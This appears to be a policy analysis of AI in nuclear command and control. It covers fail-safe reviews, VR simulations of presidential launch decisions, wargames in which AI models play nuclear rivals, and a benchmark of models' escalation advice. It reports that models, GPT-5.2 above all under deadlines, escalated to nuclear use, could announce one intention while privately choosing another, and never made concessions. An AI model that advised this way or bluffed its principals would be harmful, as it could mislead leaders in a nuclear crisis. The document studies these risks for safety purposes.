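A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for a new generation of these reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Past reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but these assumptions may not hold for AI.

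Reviewers could measure how long people take to notice AI errors, which matters most for decision time. They could insert a false AI assessment into an exercise without telling the participants, and repeat this to get an estimate. Nobody has published one. This would also fit the 2026 roundtable's advice to test the people and the software together under realistic conditions. Reviews take place in peacetime, so they don't reduce the time a president has to decide in a crisis. However, governments would probably keep the results secret, even from adversaries whom the results might reassure.

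The roundtable's policy options include avoiding designs that "automatically compress deliberation in crises". Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn human control from a broad principle into operational safeguards. A simple rule could forbid staff to give the president an earlier deadline just because the AI analysis finished early. In the example above, the deadline would stay at minute 17 and the five minutes saved would go to checking or deliberation. The president, who has sole authority, could still order an earlier launch, so the rule would bind only the staff giving the briefing.

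A second assessment can run alongside the AI system's without using any of the saved time. The system would give its answer at minute 4. Officers working directly from the satellite and radar data would give theirs at about minute 9, as they do today, and update it as radar data came in. The president could start deliberating at minute 5 and hear both answers well before minute 17. If the officers had not seen the AI output first, agreement between the two answers would be stronger evidence than either alone, and disagreement would be a reason to wait.

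This would require the government to keep a full team of people doing work that the software appeared to do faster. Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that people lose skills when they rely on machines, and a team that existed only as a backup would be an obvious target for budget cuts. The team would need regular exercises with the AI system switched off.

Neither rule would weaken deterrence much, since every weapon would remain as ready as before and the latest launch time would not change. Publishing the rules might even help. The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments may assume the worst about one another's AI, including that an adversary has connected its warning sensors to automatic launch. The Soviet designers of Perimeter at least considered doing this. Publication would tell other governments what the officers had orders to do, although they could not verify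 an American promise to reserve time for people.

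## Simulated nuclear crises played by people and by AI models against a deadline

No president has had to respond to a real missile attack, so the closest evidence of how people would behave in the minutes available comes from simulations. Researchers have also had AI models play through nuclear crises, some with a fixed last turn. A deadline leaves a person less time to think, but a model can produce as much analysis on the last turn as on the first. The approaching end may still change the model's choices.

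### The president's chair in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts a participant in the president's place and is named after the president's code card. They collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Weiner (2020) explained the reason for the simulation in *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*: deterrence assumes that leaders can weigh costs and benefits, but research on decisions suggests that people under stress often fall back on habit, past experience and emotion.

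The Guardian journalist Borger (2021) gives the fullest description of the experience in *'15 minutes to save the world'*. A siren sounded, and an officer took him down to a bunker. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 Russian missiles, probably heading for the silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. A general on a screen pointed to a clock showing 12 minutes and 44 seconds and said that all the silo missiles would be lost if it reached zero. A military aide then laid out three options, all of them strikes. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the largest 30 to 45 million.

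Borger's advisers were of limited use. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic when the alarm began. When Borger asked whether hackers could have faked the warning, his aides said it was impossible to know. One aide asked how he would face the country if he failed to respond. It took him a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn off the siren. In the end he rejected all three options and in effect improvised a policy of riding out the attack. He ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, to be launched only after warheads had landed, with the vice president to take over if he was dead.

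Few others did anything similar. Kütt told Borger that the great majority had picked one of the three strikes and very few had decided not to respond. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner on the podcast page Riles, puts the share of participants who launched lower, at two-thirds. The two accounts may cover different groups or count delayed orders like Borger's differently.

Weiner and Kütt do not appear to have published a full analysis. The data deposit in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews, with release set for December 2025. The public summaries omit the number of participants, so the margin of error on the two-thirds figure is unknown. It would be about 9 percentage points either way with 100 participants and about 17 with 30.

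Accounts also differ on the time allowed. Borger had about 15 minutes, including the briefing, while Riles mentions seven minutes to decide, the same as in Blair's timeline. In *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner (2024) describes one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that a president might well fall short of the rational decision-making that deterrence assumes. She does not mention comparing shorter and longer deadlines, so the study is evidence that people often launch when time is short, but it doesn't show that they would launch less often with more time.

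More minutes might not have helped Borger, who froze towards the end because he could think of nothing else to do. Weiner told him that some participants seemed to choose a strike just to end the ordeal. A longer countdown would help them little unless it also gave them some quiet and a way to learn more about the attack.

The countdown may have misled participants. It applied only to the silo missiles, not the submarines, but a participant could easily mistake it for the deadline for the whole decision. According to Riles, Weiner thinks people in a crisis fall back on protecting military assets rather than lives.

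Global Zero helped fund the project and worked with Weiner and Kütt on the design. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, the group's director argues for ending launch on warning and phasing out silo missiles. The simulation is built around the loss of those missiles, which suits that argument. A team with other views might have had the general discuss the submarines, which Borger's account of the briefing doesn't mention.

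Weiner tested one possible reason for the high launch rate in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when the list of options included "don't launch" than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. Those who switched would otherwise have picked the least deadly strike. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. Reading out two more options takes a few seconds, so this would fit into even the shortest decision window. However, the magazine gives no figures for the effect, and people answering a survey are not under pressure from a general.

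### Twenty-one games between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the scenario set a deadline in the other 12. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

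The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score, which the models did not see.

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return to the starting position |
| 125 and above | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations |
| 450 and above | Use of tactical nuclear weapons |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign |
| 850 | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes |
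| 950 | Final nuclear warning |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

The scores rank the actions but do not measure harm, so an action scored 900 is not five times as bad as one scored about 175.

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Its median peak escalation score was 175 (nuclear posturing) in open-ended games and 900 (between a strategic threat and a final warning) in games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 open-ended games (17%) and all 8 deadline games, counting its game against itself once for each side. If the type of game made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about 3 times in 1,000.

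Models may sometimes have crossed the 450 threshold without using a weapon, because they could jump from a low rung straight to a strategic threat at 850.

The other models did not show the same jump. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline. Against other models, it won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of four open-ended games and six of eight with a deadline. Telling a model that time is short therefore has no single predictable effect, and a government would have to test the model it planned to use.

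GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule that Payne added to simulate accidents. On any turn, there was a small chance that the game would replace a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. The game disclosed the change only to the affected model, so its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2's record is still worrying because it twice escalated far enough for a single accident to cause all-out war.

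The deadline games also exposed a weakness in the models' predictions. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that the opponent would stop short of one. An AI advisor that predicts an adversary's moves from the adversary's past restraint could make the same mistake just when the adversary is running out of time, and so could a human analyst.

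### Running out of turns and running out of minutes

A turn limit can make escalation attractive even to a player with unlimited time to think. Score a victory as 1 and a defeat as 0. Let *w* be the chance that escalating brings victory, *c* the chance that it brings catastrophe, *L* the size of that catastrophe, and *q* the chance of recovering and winning later if the player waits. A player that is losing does better to escalate when

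*w − cL > q*

Suppose *w* is 50%, *c* is 10% and *L* is 4, so that escalating is worth 0.1. If *q*, the player's chance of recovering later, is 30%, it should wait. On the last turn *q* falls to zero, and escalating becomes the better choice. Payne's games fit this pattern to some extent. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and two ended on it with nuclear strikes.

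After a missile warning, the president has only minutes to think and is about to lose the option of launching the silo missiles. Payne's games provide evidence only about the pressure of losing an option, since every model completed its full assessment on every turn.

The main problem with Payne's result is that he did not vary the deadline separately from the story. The deadline games included scenarios about a regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, while the open-ended ones included an alliance dispute and a shift in power between the two states. GPT-5.2 might have escalated because the stakes were higher. Its reasoning in the regime-survival scenario included a warning that "the existential framing and time pressure" could bias it towards the worst interpretation.

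Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, but the argument would be much stronger if he had run each scenario both with and without a deadline. About 30 games with a deadline and 30 without would usually be enough to distinguish a rise in nuclear use from 17% to 50% from chance, and they would be fairly cheap to run.

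### The same question asked five times

A larger test gives some idea of how much the wording of a scenario matters. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Seventy-six of these were about escalation and offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The team put each version of each question to every model five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

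Some versions of the benchmark's escalation scenarios had added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often in these versions. The added sentences did not set a time limit, so the benchmark cannot show the effect of a deadline. But it makes the alternative explanation of Payne's result more believable, since high stakes and a mention of nuclear weapons were enough to change some models' advice.

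The models were much more restrained in the benchmark than in Payne's games. The share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of those answers chose threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 19% of 11-turn games, still far below GPT-5.2's 100%. Differences in the task probably explain the rest. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent that was also escalating, while models in the benchmark made a single recommendation in a situation that did not develop further.

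Payne's models also had eight ways to make concessions but never used any, even when losing. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. By contrast, some people in Weiner's survey chose restraint once they saw it listed as an option. A government that tested an AI advisor only on single questions might conclude that it was more cautious than it would be in the second week of a crisis.

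All five runs of a prompt gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, on average, and the same conventional response in the rest. If a president's staff ask once, there is a 20% chance that the president will hear only about the nuclear threat and won't know that the model usually recommends the conventional response. If the staff ask five times, they have a 67% chance of getting both recommendations. They could run the five requests at the same time, so this check would fit into a decision window of a few minutes.

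They could use the same method to test how a deadline affects the advice, by asking the question with and without the sentence that gives the time left. If the recommendation changes, the president should know that the deadline caused the change. Consistent answers would be less informative, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, and that they cannot determine this from their study's design. If an American president asked an AI advisor to predict North Korean moves, its forecast might therefore depend more on the country's reputation than on the evidence it was given.

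### People weighing AI advice

In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul report on a workshop that used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The European Leadership Network (2026), which ran the workshop, says the participants came from a network of younger professionals and included military advisers. Such a prototype can help researchers learn how human and machine biases might interact, but it cannot show how a head of government would behave.

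Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. The experts and the models played separately, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an expert would respond to a model's advice. A person might reject an aggressive recommendation, or accept it as a quick way out of an unbearable decision, as some of Weiner and Kütt's participants seem to have done with the strike options.

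None of these studies measured how a real leader weighs AI advice under different time limits. An experiment could come closer by giving some participants 7 minutes to decide and others 14, and giving half of each group an AI assessment that was sometimes wrong. Researchers could then see whether the extra time helped people catch the errors. They would need about 95 people in each of the four groups, or 380 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in launches from 67% to 47%.

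Few of the 380 participants could have served as president or advised one, but their inexperience may matter less than it seems. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision, so a president facing a real warning would probably be nearly as new to it as a student in the simulation.
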